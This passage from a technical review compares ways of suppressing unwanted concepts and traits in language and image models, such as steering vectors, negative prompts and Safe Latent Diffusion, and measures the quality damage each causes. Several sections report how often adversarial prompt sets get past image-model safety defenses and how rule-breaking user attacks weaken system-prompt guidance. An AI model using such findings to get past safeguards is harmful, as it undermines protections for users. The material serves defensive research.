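Delaying subtraction could also matter in language models, because each word they generate affects the words that follow. Subtracting a sycophancy vector halfway through an answer might be too late to undo praise in the first sentence. None of these steering experiments tested this by varying when subtraction began.

There is little evidence that either reversal makes a strongly encoded behavior stronger. Ban and colleagues demonstrated reverse activation with objects that were absent from the original image. Tan and colleagues included prompts that asked for a behavior, which should raise its unsteered rate, but they mainly reported the average change in steerability rather than whether subtraction backfired more often. Azizi and colleagues found a reversal on a common behavior, refusal, but only when they tried to strengthen it; subtraction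 reduced refusal as intended.

For image models, the benchmark of essential parts comes closest to testing whether subtraction strengthens the behavior, since the parts appeared in about 80% of images. No method in the table did worse than no guidance, so subtraction can't have strengthened the behavior overall, though it may have done so on individual prompts.

A reversal would also be hard to see when the behavior is already near its maximum. If a model shows the behavior 98% of the time and subtraction raises its log-odds by 2, the rate becomes 99.7%. In a test of a hundred outputs, the subtraction would seem to have no effect.

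## When stronger subtraction damages the output

Subtraction may seem to have no effect on a very common behavior until it is made stronger. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, reducing a behavior that appears 99.97% of the time to 50% takes twice the strength needed for one that appears 98% of the time. The extra strength can make the whole output worse, including parts unrelated to the behavior. Steered language models start to repeat themselves or lose track of the question, and image models produce distorted pictures or fail to draw what the user asked for.

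### Why large pushes cause damage

The later layers of a language model learned to process the activations that real text produces, which fill only a small part of activation space. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that these layers become less reliable as steering moves an activation farther from that region. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that after steering with a random vector, the probability that another prompt would produce exactly the same activation is zero. But this is also true of weak steering, which often does little harm, so an activation's distance from normal activations must matter more than whether a prompt could produce it.

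Steering can move an activation a long way. According to *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), a steering vector often has to be about as long as the activation itself, or longer. If the two are equally long and at right angles, the steered activation is 1.41 times as long as the original. Because most models rescale activations before each layer uses them, the original content, including information about the topic, the grammar and the user's question, shrinks to 71% of its former size. If the vector is still at right angles but twice as long, only 45% remains.

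Noise predictions can grow in a similar way. With guidance scale s, the standard negative-prompt rule takes the prediction for the prompt and adds (s − 1) × (prompt prediction − negative prediction). Suppose the prompt prediction has length 1, like the real noise, and the difference between the two predictions has length 0.2 and is at right angles to the prompt prediction. The guided prediction then has length 1.64 at a scale of 7.5 and 3.9 at a scale of 20. The sampler removes more noise than the image contains, and the network makes its next prediction from an image unlike the images it was trained on.

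### Coherence under steering

Bas and Novak tested their 50 behaviors at steering strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviors became more pronounced at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompts. The steering average appears to include the highest strengths, so it probably exaggerates how much coherence a careful developer would lose.

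Some of the damage may come from noise in the vector. When Bas and Novak computed the vector for a vegan persona from more examples, they could apply it at higher strengths before the model's answers broke down.

These tests only added behaviors. *Steering at the Source* (2026) tested both adding and subtracting traits in Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting a trait began to reduce coherence once the suppression became excessive, but adding the trait reduced coherence sooner and more steeply. This may be because subtraction leads toward neutral answers, which the model often gives anyway, while addition leads toward extreme ones. Declines on tests of knowledge and fluency did not predict the loss of coherence.

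Subtraction can still do serious damage. Tang and colleagues subtracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three models at strengths up to 3. Coherence stayed above 89% except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B at full strength, which reduced it to 40%. The unsteered models had shown these traits only 4–34% of the time, so this kind of breakdown can happen even when a model doesn't show the trait strongly by default.

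### Knowledge and arithmetic

Researchers often check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), mild subtraction of vectors for four behaviors, such as power-seeking, left Llama 2 7B's accuracy within half a percentage point of its original 45.9%.

Tang and colleagues use persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced them in 2025. Chen and Arditi later recommended adding the vectors during fine-tuning rather than subtracting them during generation, because this preserves MMLU accuracy, as Tang and colleagues report.

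In more recent tests, subtracting one persona vector reduced knowledge only slightly. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B prompts designed to elicit evil, hallucinating or sycophantic answers, then subtracted the matching vectors. They tested knowledge with MMLU and math with GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Another language model scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100.

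| Model and subtracted vectors | Trait score before → after | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | – | 68.3% | 77.1% |
| Llama, evil | 95 → 59 | 68.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 → 79 | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 → 54 | 68.1% | 76.3% |
| Llama, all three | 95 → 17, 98 → 56, 92 → 28 | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen, none | – | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen, evil | 70 → 13 | 71.6% | 78.3% |
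| Qwen, hallucination | 80 → 39 | 71.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 → 11 | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen, all three | 70 → 1, 80 → 29, 65 → 3 | 70.6% | 6.2% |

Subtracting all three vectors changes the model's activations more than subtracting one. If the vectors are equally long and at right angles to each other, their sum is 1.7 times as long as each of them, and it is longer still if they point partly in the same direction. Subtracting all three suppressed every trait further, but it lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 22 points and Qwen's by 72. MMLU scores fell by little more than a point in either model, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen almost no damage.

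The likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer only has to remain more probable than the other options, while a math problem requires many correct steps in a row. If steering gives each token a 1% chance of a fatal error, only about 37% of 100-token solutions avoid one.

The single-vector results don't show how much subtraction could lower a trait score. Perin and colleagues chose each strength by adding the vector and looking for the strongest effect that kept coherence at 70 or above, then subtracted the vector at that same strength. A developer who found Llama's evil score still at 59 after subtraction would probably increase the strength.

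A low trait score can also result from damage to the model. Perin and colleagues tested Steer2Edit, a method that turns steering vectors into changes to a model's weights. It lowered Qwen's hallucination score from 80 to 34, but coherence fell to almost zero and MMLU accuracy fell to 24%, about the same as guessing among four options.

Perin and colleagues' own method also turns a steering vector into a weight change, but with much better results. It lowered Llama's evil score from 95 to 0.5 and left GSM8K accuracy at 76.7%. With all three traits suppressed, GSM8K accuracy was 79.2% in Llama and 69.6% in Qwen. The changed weights still push along the steering vector, but the size of the push depends on the input. The method also usually spreads the push over several layers. These results show that a model can lose a strongly expressed trait without losing its ability to do arithmetic, although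 the method isn't inference-time steering.

### When the behavior was useful

Performance can also fall because the suppressed behavior was helping. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They took one such model, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and subtracted a direction associated with checking a conclusion by a second method.

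On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the number of checks per response fell from 13 to 9, and the average length fell from 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of about one of the competition's 30 problems, which could easily be chance.

Fang and colleagues suggest that the loss, if real, comes from removing steps that are sometimes useful. They chose strengths low enough to avoid repetitive output, which makes a general breakdown less likely. Subtracting a random vector of the same length would help tell the two explanations apart. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be the push itself rather than the removal of useful steps.

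### Safe Latent Diffusion at three strengths

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Patrick Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows the same trade-off in images. It subtracts the model's prediction for a text description of unwanted content, but only where that prediction is close to the one for the user's prompt. The stronger presets subtract more, start earlier and act on more of the image.

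Jain and colleagues compared three of these presets on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Most columns below show how often the prompts produced the unwanted content. The I2P prompts are risky but not optimized as attacks. FID is measured on images generated from harmless captions.

| Defense | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell (77) | Nudity, MMA-Diffusion | Nudity, I2P | Violence, Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
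| None | 85.3% | 95.7% | 17.8% | 99.6% | 16.7 |
| Medium | 92.6% | 65.7% | 4.0% | 97.2% | 21.2 |
| Strong | 56.8% | 61.3% | 2.3% | 80.4% | 24.4 |
| Max | 23.2% | 52.1% | 1.7% | 40.4% | 28.8 |
| Standard negative prompt | 17.9% | 44.4% | 0.7% | 94.8% | 18.3 |

The Medium preset removes more than three quarters of the nudity on the I2P prompts, so a developer concerned only with those prompts could stop there. Medium worsens FID by 4.5 points but gives no protection against the Ring-A-Bell nudity attacks. Reducing those attacks to 23% requires the Max preset, which worsens FID by 12 points. FID is measured on the same images for both prompt sets. Suppressing content that the prompts elicit strongly therefore worsens FID more because it requires a stronger preset.

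Some of this damage is specific to Safe Latent Diffusion. The standard negative prompt suppressed nudity better than Max on all three sets and worsened FID by only 1.6 points. But it was less effective against violence, letting through 95% of attacks compared with 40% for Max.

### Damage to other objects

Serious damage to the output may not show up in FID. Jain and colleagues also suppressed ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, golf balls and French horns. They prompted Stable Diffusion for each of the ten and used an image classifier to check whether the requested object appeared. RECE, in the last row of the table, changes the model's weights.

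| Method | Suppressed object recognized | Other objects recognized |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Standard negative prompt | 19.4% | 56.9% |
| TraSCE | 0.06% | 55.8% |
| RECE | 0.3% | 78.5% |

TraSCE, Jain and colleagues' modified form of negative prompting, almost eliminated the suppressed objects, but recognition of the other objects fell by 22 points. Nearly all of that loss also occurs with a standard negative prompt, so TraSCE's additions aren't the main cause. When a user asks for a church and the negative prompt is "golf ball", negative prompting still pushes the image away from golf balls, even though there are none to remove. An explicit list of concepts to preserve helps RECE avoid the loss in recognition.

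In the nudity tests, the same two methods worsened FID by less than 2 points. Those tests used different negative prompts, so they don't measure the same damage. FID compares the overall statistics of two groups of images, so a set of realistic pictures can score well even if many don't show the requested object. A good FID is therefore weak evidence that a model still follows its prompts, much as a good MMLU score is weak evidence that it can still work through a math problem.

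### Subtracting only when the behavior appears

Much of this damage falls on outputs that never needed steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, reduce it with a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the steering to apply. With a steering vector v, strength α and gate g, the activation h becomes

h′ = h − gαv

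A small classifier at each steered layer sets the gate g by estimating the probability that an activation belongs to the unwanted behavior. The classifier for toxic language learned from only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. The method computes g separately for each token, so it can steer one part of an answer strongly and leave the rest almost unchanged.

The gate allows more suppression for the same loss of quality. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods at settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3% and raised perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) by at most 5%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, contrastive activation addition lowered toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate lowered it to 9.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, toxicity fell from 18.5% to 4.5% without the gate and 3.5% with it. Conditional activation steering, which decides whether to steer each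 input but doesn't vary the strength, lowered Gemma's toxicity only to 14.1%.

In another example, a model was steered away from bananas and given the opening of a fairy tale. Ordinary steering made it continue with programming terms, but with the gate it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

The gate's advantage shrinks when the behavior is almost always present, because the formula approaches ordinary steering as g approaches 1. Suppose that ordinary steering lowers quality by 10 points on every input, that the loss with gating is proportional to g, and that g is 0.9 when the behavior is present and 0.1 otherwise. The average loss with gating is 1.4 points if 5% of inputs show the behavior, but 8.8 points if 98% do, which is close to the loss from ordinary steering.

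A gate helps when the behavior is confined to some inputs, even if it is almost certain on those inputs. For example, even if attacks nearly always succeed, a gate could keep the defense against them from affecting ordinary images. It would help much less with a model that flatters every user. The gate would also be harder to train, because its classifier needs examples without the behavior and such a model produces few of them. The language tests don't cover this case, since unsteered toxicity was at most 29%.

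Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also tried the gate in DMD2, an image model that generates a picture in one step. They steered it to blur pictures of six chosen subjects, such as bananas or castles. Without the gate, all images became blurry, but with it, images of the chosen subjects became much blurrier than the rest. The gate therefore detected content that was in every relevant prompt, but the blur usually spread beyond the object. Because blurring damages an image on purpose, the test can't show whether a gate would let a model remove a banana and keep the rest of the picture sharp.

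A gate can also allow too much subtraction. Safe Latent Diffusion has a gate, but its Max preset raised FID on harmless captions far more than an ungated negative prompt did. Like Dynamic Negative Guidance, a gate depends on an accurate estimate of whether the concept is present.

### Keeping activations in the normal range

Other methods limit the damage by controlling how far steering moves an activation. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets the strength for each input according to how far that input lies within the usual distribution of activations, and reports coherent text without collapse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares a fixed strength with two methods that move activations much less. At strengths of 4 or more, steering toward compassion with the fixed method lengthened answers from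 about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while the other two methods kept them at or below their usual length.

Such limits may keep steering too weak to suppress a strongly encoded behavior. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* instead proposes steering at full strength, then using a diffusion model trained on activations to move the result back into the normal range. That should work well for a behavior that only unusual prompts elicit. But if the behavior is the model's default, it is part of the normal range, and the correction could bring it back.

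Good benchmark scores for adaptive methods can also be misleading. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that chooses the strength of personality vectors for each input and preserves MMLU scores. The method chose strengths near zero on MMLU questions, so these scores don't show what strong steering does to an answer.

### Comparing the damage across text and images

Subtracting all three persona vectors reduced Llama's accuracy on math problems by 29% of its original value, and TraSCE reduced Stable Diffusion's accuracy on other objects by the same proportion. The match is a coincidence because errors affect the two scores differently. One wrong step can ruin a math solution, while a badly drawn church can still be recognizable. The baselines also aren't comparable, and there is no known way to convert a steering strength of 2 into a guidance scale.

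Some language model measures have rough counterparts for image models. Perplexity and FID both compare a model with real data. Math accuracy and object recognition both show whether the model can still do what the user asked. But a 12-point rise in FID can't be converted into MMLU points.

Comparing the shapes of the curves is more useful. For each model, researchers could find the strengths that lower a behavior's log-odds by 1, 2, 3 and so on, then measure the loss on unrelated tasks at each strength. This would show whether quality declines gradually or collapses, and whether it does so before the behavior becomes rare. Perin and colleagues' results are too sparse for this comparison, and Safe Latent Diffusion's presets are unsuitable because they change several settings at once.

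### How much the damage depends on the behavior

At a fixed strength, subtraction doesn't seem to do more damage when the model shows the unwanted content more often. Jain and colleagues' results for ten objects allow a rough check. Without suppression, the classifier recognized cassette players in 16% of the images meant to show them and French horns in 99.6%. Suppressing cassette players with TraSCE lowered recognition of the other objects by 22 percentage points, and suppressing French horns lowered it by 21. Across all ten objects, the correlation between an object's recognition rate without suppression and the loss in recognition of the others when it is suppressed is about −0.3. Ten objects are too few to establish a negative relationship. The low rate for cassette players may also mean that the classifier recognizes them poorly.

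Subtraction tends to damage the output more when a behavior is strongly encoded, mainly because removing the behavior requires a stronger subtraction, as the presets of Safe Latent Diffusion illustrate. The reason the behavior is frequent may also matter. Suppose that ordinary activations measure 2 along a sycophancy vector and that a prompt asking for flattery raises this to 4. Subtracting 2 then returns the activation to its ordinary value. If the model instead flatters everyone by default, its ordinary activations already measure 4, and subtracting 2 takes them outside the range that the later layers usually receive.

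By this reasoning, suppressing a default should damage the output more than suppressing a behavior that a prompt elicits, even when both appear 98% of the time. Perin and colleagues used prompts to elicit their traits, so their results may understate the damage from suppressing a default. To test this, researchers could choose a default and a prompted behavior that appear equally often without steering, subtract enough to halve both rates, and compare how much worse the model does on math problems in each case. In an image model, they could do the same with a feature the model adds unprompted and one named in the prompt.

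## Experiments that apply each method to the other kind of model

Comparing a steering vector in a language model with a negative prompt in an image model changes the method and the model at once. If sycophancy gives way to a steering vector and the mustache survives a negative prompt, the reason could be the arithmetic of the two methods or the networks they act on. Separating these causes takes the other two combinations as well:

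| | Steering vector | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Usual pairing: subtract a direction from the activations | Crossed pairing: subtract the scores that an unwanted prompt gives to each possible next token |
| Image model | Crossed pairing: subtract a direction from the activations | Usual pairing: subtract the noise prediction for an unwanted prompt |

If a method causes a failure, the failure should also occur when that method is applied to the other kind of model. For example, if guidance collapse comes from the method, it should occur in language models that use negative prompts but not in image models that use steering vectors. A failure that comes from image models themselves should occur in them with either method.

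### Steering vectors in image models

*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) applies the steering method used in language models to diffusion models with few changes. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in the unwanted concept, such as "junco, with Snoopy" and "junco" (a small bird). For each pair, it generates two images from the same starting noise and records the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. It averages these outputs over image patches and over all pairs, then takes the difference between the averages with and without the concept, which gives one vector per layer and step. It uses 50 pairs for a character such as Snoopy and 210 for an abstract concept such as nudity.

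A fixed subtraction would remove too much from some patches and too little from others. CASteer therefore measures how far each patch extends along the vector and subtracts in proportion:

new output = output − β × max(output · v̂, 0) × v̂

Here v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1. With β = 1, the formula removes the component along the vector, as some methods for language models do. Gaintseva and colleagues use β = 2, which reverses the component. If a patch's component along the Snoopy vector is 3, it becomes −3. A component of 0.2 becomes −0.2, and a negative component stays the same. In SDXL, they found that this component was high on the patches that formed Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and a dog.

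Guidance collapse can't occur in CASteer, because the method never compares the predictions for two texts. It subtracts more from patches that contain more of the concept.

The table compares CASteer with Safe Latent Diffusion on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two rows show how often GPT-4o recognized the artist whose style each method was meant to remove. The other rows show how often a classifier flagged images generated from the I2P prompts.

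| Unwanted content | No defense | Safe Latent Diffusion | CASteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 95% | 95% | 25% |
| Kelly McKernan's style | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| Sexual content | 60% | 52% | 21% |
| Violence | 46% | 32% | 28% |
| Hate | 44% | 23% | 29% |
| Harassment | 38% | 22% | 26% |

Of these, Van Gogh's style comes closest to strongly encoded content, and its log-odds fell by about 4. But every rate for the two artists is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that GPT-4o judged only about 20 images per artist. In the last four rows, CASteer used one vector, the average of the vectors for seven kinds of content. Averaging vectors that point in different directions weakens each of them, which may be why Safe Latent Diffusion did better against hate and harassment.

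CASteer's lead was largest on nudity. A detector counted 646 exposed body parts, including feet and armpits, in images generated without any defense, 212 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 7 with CASteer. Gaintseva and colleagues group Safe Latent Diffusion with negative prompts, but they used its Medium preset, which blocks less nudity than a plain negative prompt does. When Jain and colleagues tested both on the I2P prompts, the negative prompt let through only about a sixth as much nudity as Medium. CASteer may well beat a plain negative prompt too, though by much less than 212 to 7.

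Jain and colleagues saw negative prompts fail under attack in Stable Diffusion 1.4. CASteer, which uses a different kind of subtraction, removes much of the unwanted content from the same model's images, so the failure is not due only to the type of model. But CASteer adapts its strength to each patch, so its success is little evidence of how well a fixed vector would work.

The method also damaged other content in image models, though not in every test. Ordinary captions gave slightly better images with the nudity vector than without it, with an FID of 13.0 instead of 14.0. Removing Snoopy, however, also changed pictures of other things. The FID between original and steered images was 90 for Mickey Mouse and 37 for legislators, compared with 22 and 5.5 for SPM, a method that trains a small add-on to the model. But SPM removed Snoopy less reliably, since people still saw him in 44% of its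 images and in only 3% of CASteer's. Negative prompts are evidently not the only reason that image models lose wanted content.

For SDXL, the researchers took the vectors from a distilled version that generates an image in one step and applied them at every step of the full model. A concept's vector therefore seems to stay useful throughout denoising, much as a language model's steering vector does across tokens.

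### One method on both kinds of model

*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* goes further and applies the same procedure to language models and image models. The method, activation transport, treats each number in an activation separately. The researchers collect a few hundred values of that number from prompts or texts with the unwanted concept and a few hundred from ones without it. They sort both lists, match the smallest value with the smallest and so on, and fit a straight line:

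new value = ω × old value + β

Ordinary steering is the special case ω = 1, which moves every value by the same amount. Suppose a number ranges from 2 to 6 when the concept is present and from 0 to 2 when it is absent, with averages of 4 and 1. Subtracting 3 gives the correct average of 1, but the values then range from −1 to 3 instead of from 0 to 2. With ω = 0.5 and β = −1, 2 becomes 0 and 6 becomes 2, so both the average and the range match. A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of this change to apply.

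For language models, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B 1,000 prompts known to draw out toxic text and counted toxic continuations with a classifier:

| Model | Toxic without steering | Constant shift | Fitted line | MMLU, before → fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 65.3% → 64.5% |

The fitted line cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma and 4.3 in Llama. The constant shift did equally well, so correcting the spread made no visible difference on this task. Toxicity was already rare, so these factors correspond to drops in log-odds of about 2.0 in Gemma and 1.5 in Llama. A drop of 2 would reduce a behavior that occurs 98% of the time to only about 87%.

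For images, the researchers used FLUX.1-schnell and a four-step version of SDXL. They fitted the lines on prompts that did or didn't ask for a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, then tested captions with phrases such as "without a pink elephant", which often make the animal appear. In SDXL, activation transport removed the animals from the plate of banana and cheese, where a negative prompt had failed. In FLUX, it left a white bear in a picture of a cake and a gorilla in a picture of a sandwich. At full strength, it sometimes also changed the rest of the picture. These are selected images, and in all of them the animal came from the wording of the prompt, so they don't test whether the method can remove something the model adds by default or a feature as tightly bound to its subject as Chaplin's mustache.

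Full strength (λ = 1) generally worked best in both language and image models. Another steering method, which pushes activations along a direction from a trained classifier, needed strengths from 1 to 8 depending on the model and task. When that method removed animals from SDXL's pictures, it usually destroyed much of the remaining content. Damage may therefore be hard to compare across text and images partly because of how researchers define strength, and a scale tied to the model's own activations reduces this difficulty.

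When activation transport suppresses a concept, it changes only activation values within the range found in the examples. This avoids unpredictable changes, but the method could fail to suppress strongly encoded behaviors, because an unusually strong request could push activations past that range.

### When one direction is too simple

Steering with a fixed vector relies on the assumption that a concept lies along a straight line in activation space. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in FLUX.1 with concepts that have natural intermediate stages. For hair, the stages were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They generated images of all five stages from the same starting noise, so that differences in the activations came mainly from the hair.

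The intermediate stages lay well off the line between the first and the last. The part of the change that pointed away from the line was usually more than 0.7 times as long as the whole change. Moving along the line also produced poor intermediate images, because the hair stayed straight most of the way and then abruptly became curly.

Their alternative, KANSteer, learns a curve through the stages. It first estimates an activation's position z on the curve, then adds the difference between two points:

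steering vector = curve(z + α) − curve(z)

If the curve is a straight line, this difference is the same everywhere and the method reduces to ordinary steering. Otherwise, the direction depends on how much of the concept the image already has. Butt and colleagues learned both the straight direction and the curve from the same five stages. In FLUX.1-schnell with one step, the FID between steered images and directly prompted ones was 47.9 for the straight direction and 28.6 for the curve. The curve learned from one-step activations also worked better in FLUX.1-dev, which takes 50 steps, with an FID of 33.8 against 46.7 for the straight direction.

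The curve's advantage over the straight direction depended on the concept. Human age lies close to a straight line, and both methods reached the oldest stage. For curly hair, the changes predicted by the straight direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.20 with the real changes, compared with 0.88 for the curve.

These tests moved images between stages and never removed a concept completely. Removal only requires reaching the right endpoint, which a straight direction often does with some loss of realism. A developer who wants to reduce flattery or lighten facial hair, rather than remove it, depends on the intermediate stages. The problem also applies to language models. Butt and colleagues cite evidence that these models represent the days of the week as a circle, so moving from Monday to Tuesday takes a different direction than moving from Thursday to Friday.

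### Negative prompts in language models

Guidance moved from image models to language models in 2023, when Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, derived a version for text. They wanted text that is plausible in itself and fits the prompt especially well, so they raised the second factor to a power s:

P(text) × P(prompt | text)^s

By Bayes' rule, P(prompt | text) is proportional to P(text | prompt) / P(text). Substituting this gives

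P(text | prompt)^s / P(text)^(s−1)

which has the same form as the density that guidance aims for in image models. A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so Sanchez and colleagues apply the rule one token at a time. In logarithms, the score of each candidate token is

guided score = score without prompt + s × (score with prompt − score without prompt)

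The language version of a negative prompt replaces "without prompt" with "under the negative prompt". Unlike an image model, a language model needs no special training for this, because it can already continue a text with or without a prompt before it.

The rule is exact for a single token but approximate for a whole answer, because the software rescales the probabilities at every token so that they add up to 100%, and the amount of rescaling depends on the words so far. Guidance in image models is also approximate, but for a different reason.

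The formula implies that guidance collapse can also happen in text. Suppose that a model flatters users by default, with log-odds of 4 under an ordinary system prompt, and that a negative prompt asking for flattery raises this only to 4.2. At a guidance scale of 3, the log-odds fall to 4 − 2 × 0.2 = 3.6, and the rate of flattery drops from 98.2% to 97.3%. The negative prompt fails here because the model flatters by default under both prompts. A steering vector that lowers the log-odds by 3 would reduce the rate to 73%.

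The collapse could also get worse as an answer gets longer. The model makes both predictions from the same unfinished text, so once the first sentence flatters the user, the model may continue in that tone under either prompt.

Sanchez and colleagues tested negative prompts on the chatbot GPT4All-J. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default system prompt, and the main prompt was an edited system prompt that asked for a sad response, for example. Subtracting the default emphasizes the developer's changes. In 611 votes from 71 people, the guided answers did best at a guidance scale of 3, where people judged that they followed the system prompt better than unguided answers in 75% of comparisons. At that scale, the guided answers were about as relevant to the user's question as the unguided ones, but they became less relevant starting at a scale of 4.

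Text seems to tolerate much less guidance than images do. With ordinary guidance, a small code-writing model solved 11.0% of programming problems at a scale of 1, 11.8% at 1.1 and 8.6% at 2. On grade-school math, stronger guidance left more answers in a valid format, but fewer of them were correct. Stable Diffusion routinely uses a scale of 7.5. The scales multiply different quantities, so their values can't be compared directly, but developers still seem to have less room in text to make up for a weak negative prompt with stronger guidance.

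Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used guidance for a task closer to suppression. They tried to make a language model follow the rules in its system prompt, such as staying on one topic, even when a user's message conflicts with them. For each token, they compared the model's scores with and without the system prompt and amplified the difference. They also blocked tokens to which the model gave a very low probability. This helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct follow its system prompt on a range of tests. It gave little or no improvement on S-RuLES, a test in which users try to make a model break its rules, or in a version of Llama that the researchers had already trained on pairs of good and bad answers.

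The pattern makes sense if guidance can only amplify a difference the system prompt already makes. Under a successful attack, the scores with and without the system prompt could become nearly equal, which would be guidance collapse in text. However, Mu and colleagues didn't measure that gap, and another possible explanation is that a well-trained model has less room to improve.

The negative prompt didn't name an unwanted behavior in either study, so these experiments don't confirm that guidance collapse occurs in language models, although it follows from the formula. A direct test would be to give a sycophantic model the negative prompt "Agree with everything the user says" and compare its answers with those it gives to the same questions under a steering vector.

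### Steering text that a model denoises

Masked diffusion language models generate text by denoising. They start with an answer made of blanks and fill them in over a series of steps, working on many positions at once. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that steering has the most influence during the early denoising steps and in the middle to late layers.

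Negative prompts in image models show nearly the opposite timing, since most of the early subtraction in Ban and colleagues' experiments had no useful effect. A steering vector is computed beforehand from examples, so unlike a negative prompt, it doesn't depend on the output having begun to take shape. The delay therefore probably comes from negative prompts rather than from denoising in general. The comparison is imperfect because a half-blank sentence differs from a noisy image, and the first words the model fills in constrain all the others.

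### One set of weights for text and images

Experiments that apply a method to the other kind of model still compare different networks. Unified multimodal models remove that difference because they generate both text and images with the same weights. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used three of these models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, to test whether a steering vector made from text also steers images, and whether one made from images also steers text.

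Zeng and colleagues made each vector from 100 pairs. A text pair might be "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". For an image pair, they used an editing model to make two copies of a picture, one with the person happier and one with the person sadder. They added the vector to a small range of layers while the model generated text or images. A judge model then compared the steered and unsteered outputs, presented in random order, and picked the one that showed more of the concept. They summarized the judge's choices over a range of steering strengths as a score for each vector, then divided the transferred vector's score by that of the vector made from the same kind of data as the output being steered.

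In UniAR's middle layers, text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. Averaged over the three models and several layer ranges, the ratio varied widely between concepts:

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Blue or red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
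| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In Emu3.5 and Liquid, the image vectors were weak even on images, so text vectors could easily outperform them, giving a ratio above 1 even without excellent transfer. Zeng and colleagues cite an earlier study that found transfer mostly from text to images. That study mainly used a model with separate weights for text and images, which may explain the difference.

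Transfer worked even though text and images lie far apart in the models' activation space. In UniAR, the average happy image was over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. If happy and sad sentences lay at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and happy and sad images at (30, 1) and (30, −1), the two groups would be far apart, but the same direction would lead from sad to happy in both. The real directions matched only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 for emotion.

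Vectors for concepts that seem to exist in only one medium also affected output in the other. A vector for formal language, built from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", made the clothes of people in pictures more formal. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts that mentioned blurriness.

The study also allows a rare comparison of damage to text and images within one network. For text, the effect of steering peaked at about 40% of the strength range, where fluency had dropped to about three quarters of normal, and fluency collapsed at higher strengths. For images, at 60% of the range, steering had reached more than 90% of its greatest effect and coherence was still around 90% of normal. Zeng and colleagues set the ranges separately, ending each one just past the point where outputs broke down, so these percentages don't refer to equal strengths. Still,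 steering reduced quality less for images than for text.

All three models are autoregressive (they generate images, like text, one token at a time), so the results can't show how a diffusion model would respond. The test prompts were also neutral, such as a wooden chair in a large empty room, so Zeng and colleagues did not test whether steering can suppress strongly encoded content. A researcher could test this with the same models by asking for a cheerful story and a picture of a cheerful person, confirming that both come out cheerful almost every time, and then subtracting the same happiness vector while generating each.

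### Telling a model to leave something out

The simplest way to suppress a concept is to ask the model to leave it out, without subtracting anything. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that instruction-tuned language models, which are trained to follow written requests, can exclude a concept when told to. They tested whether diffusion models can do the same by asking them to forget everything about Vincent van Gogh and then draw him. The models still drew him or painted in his style.

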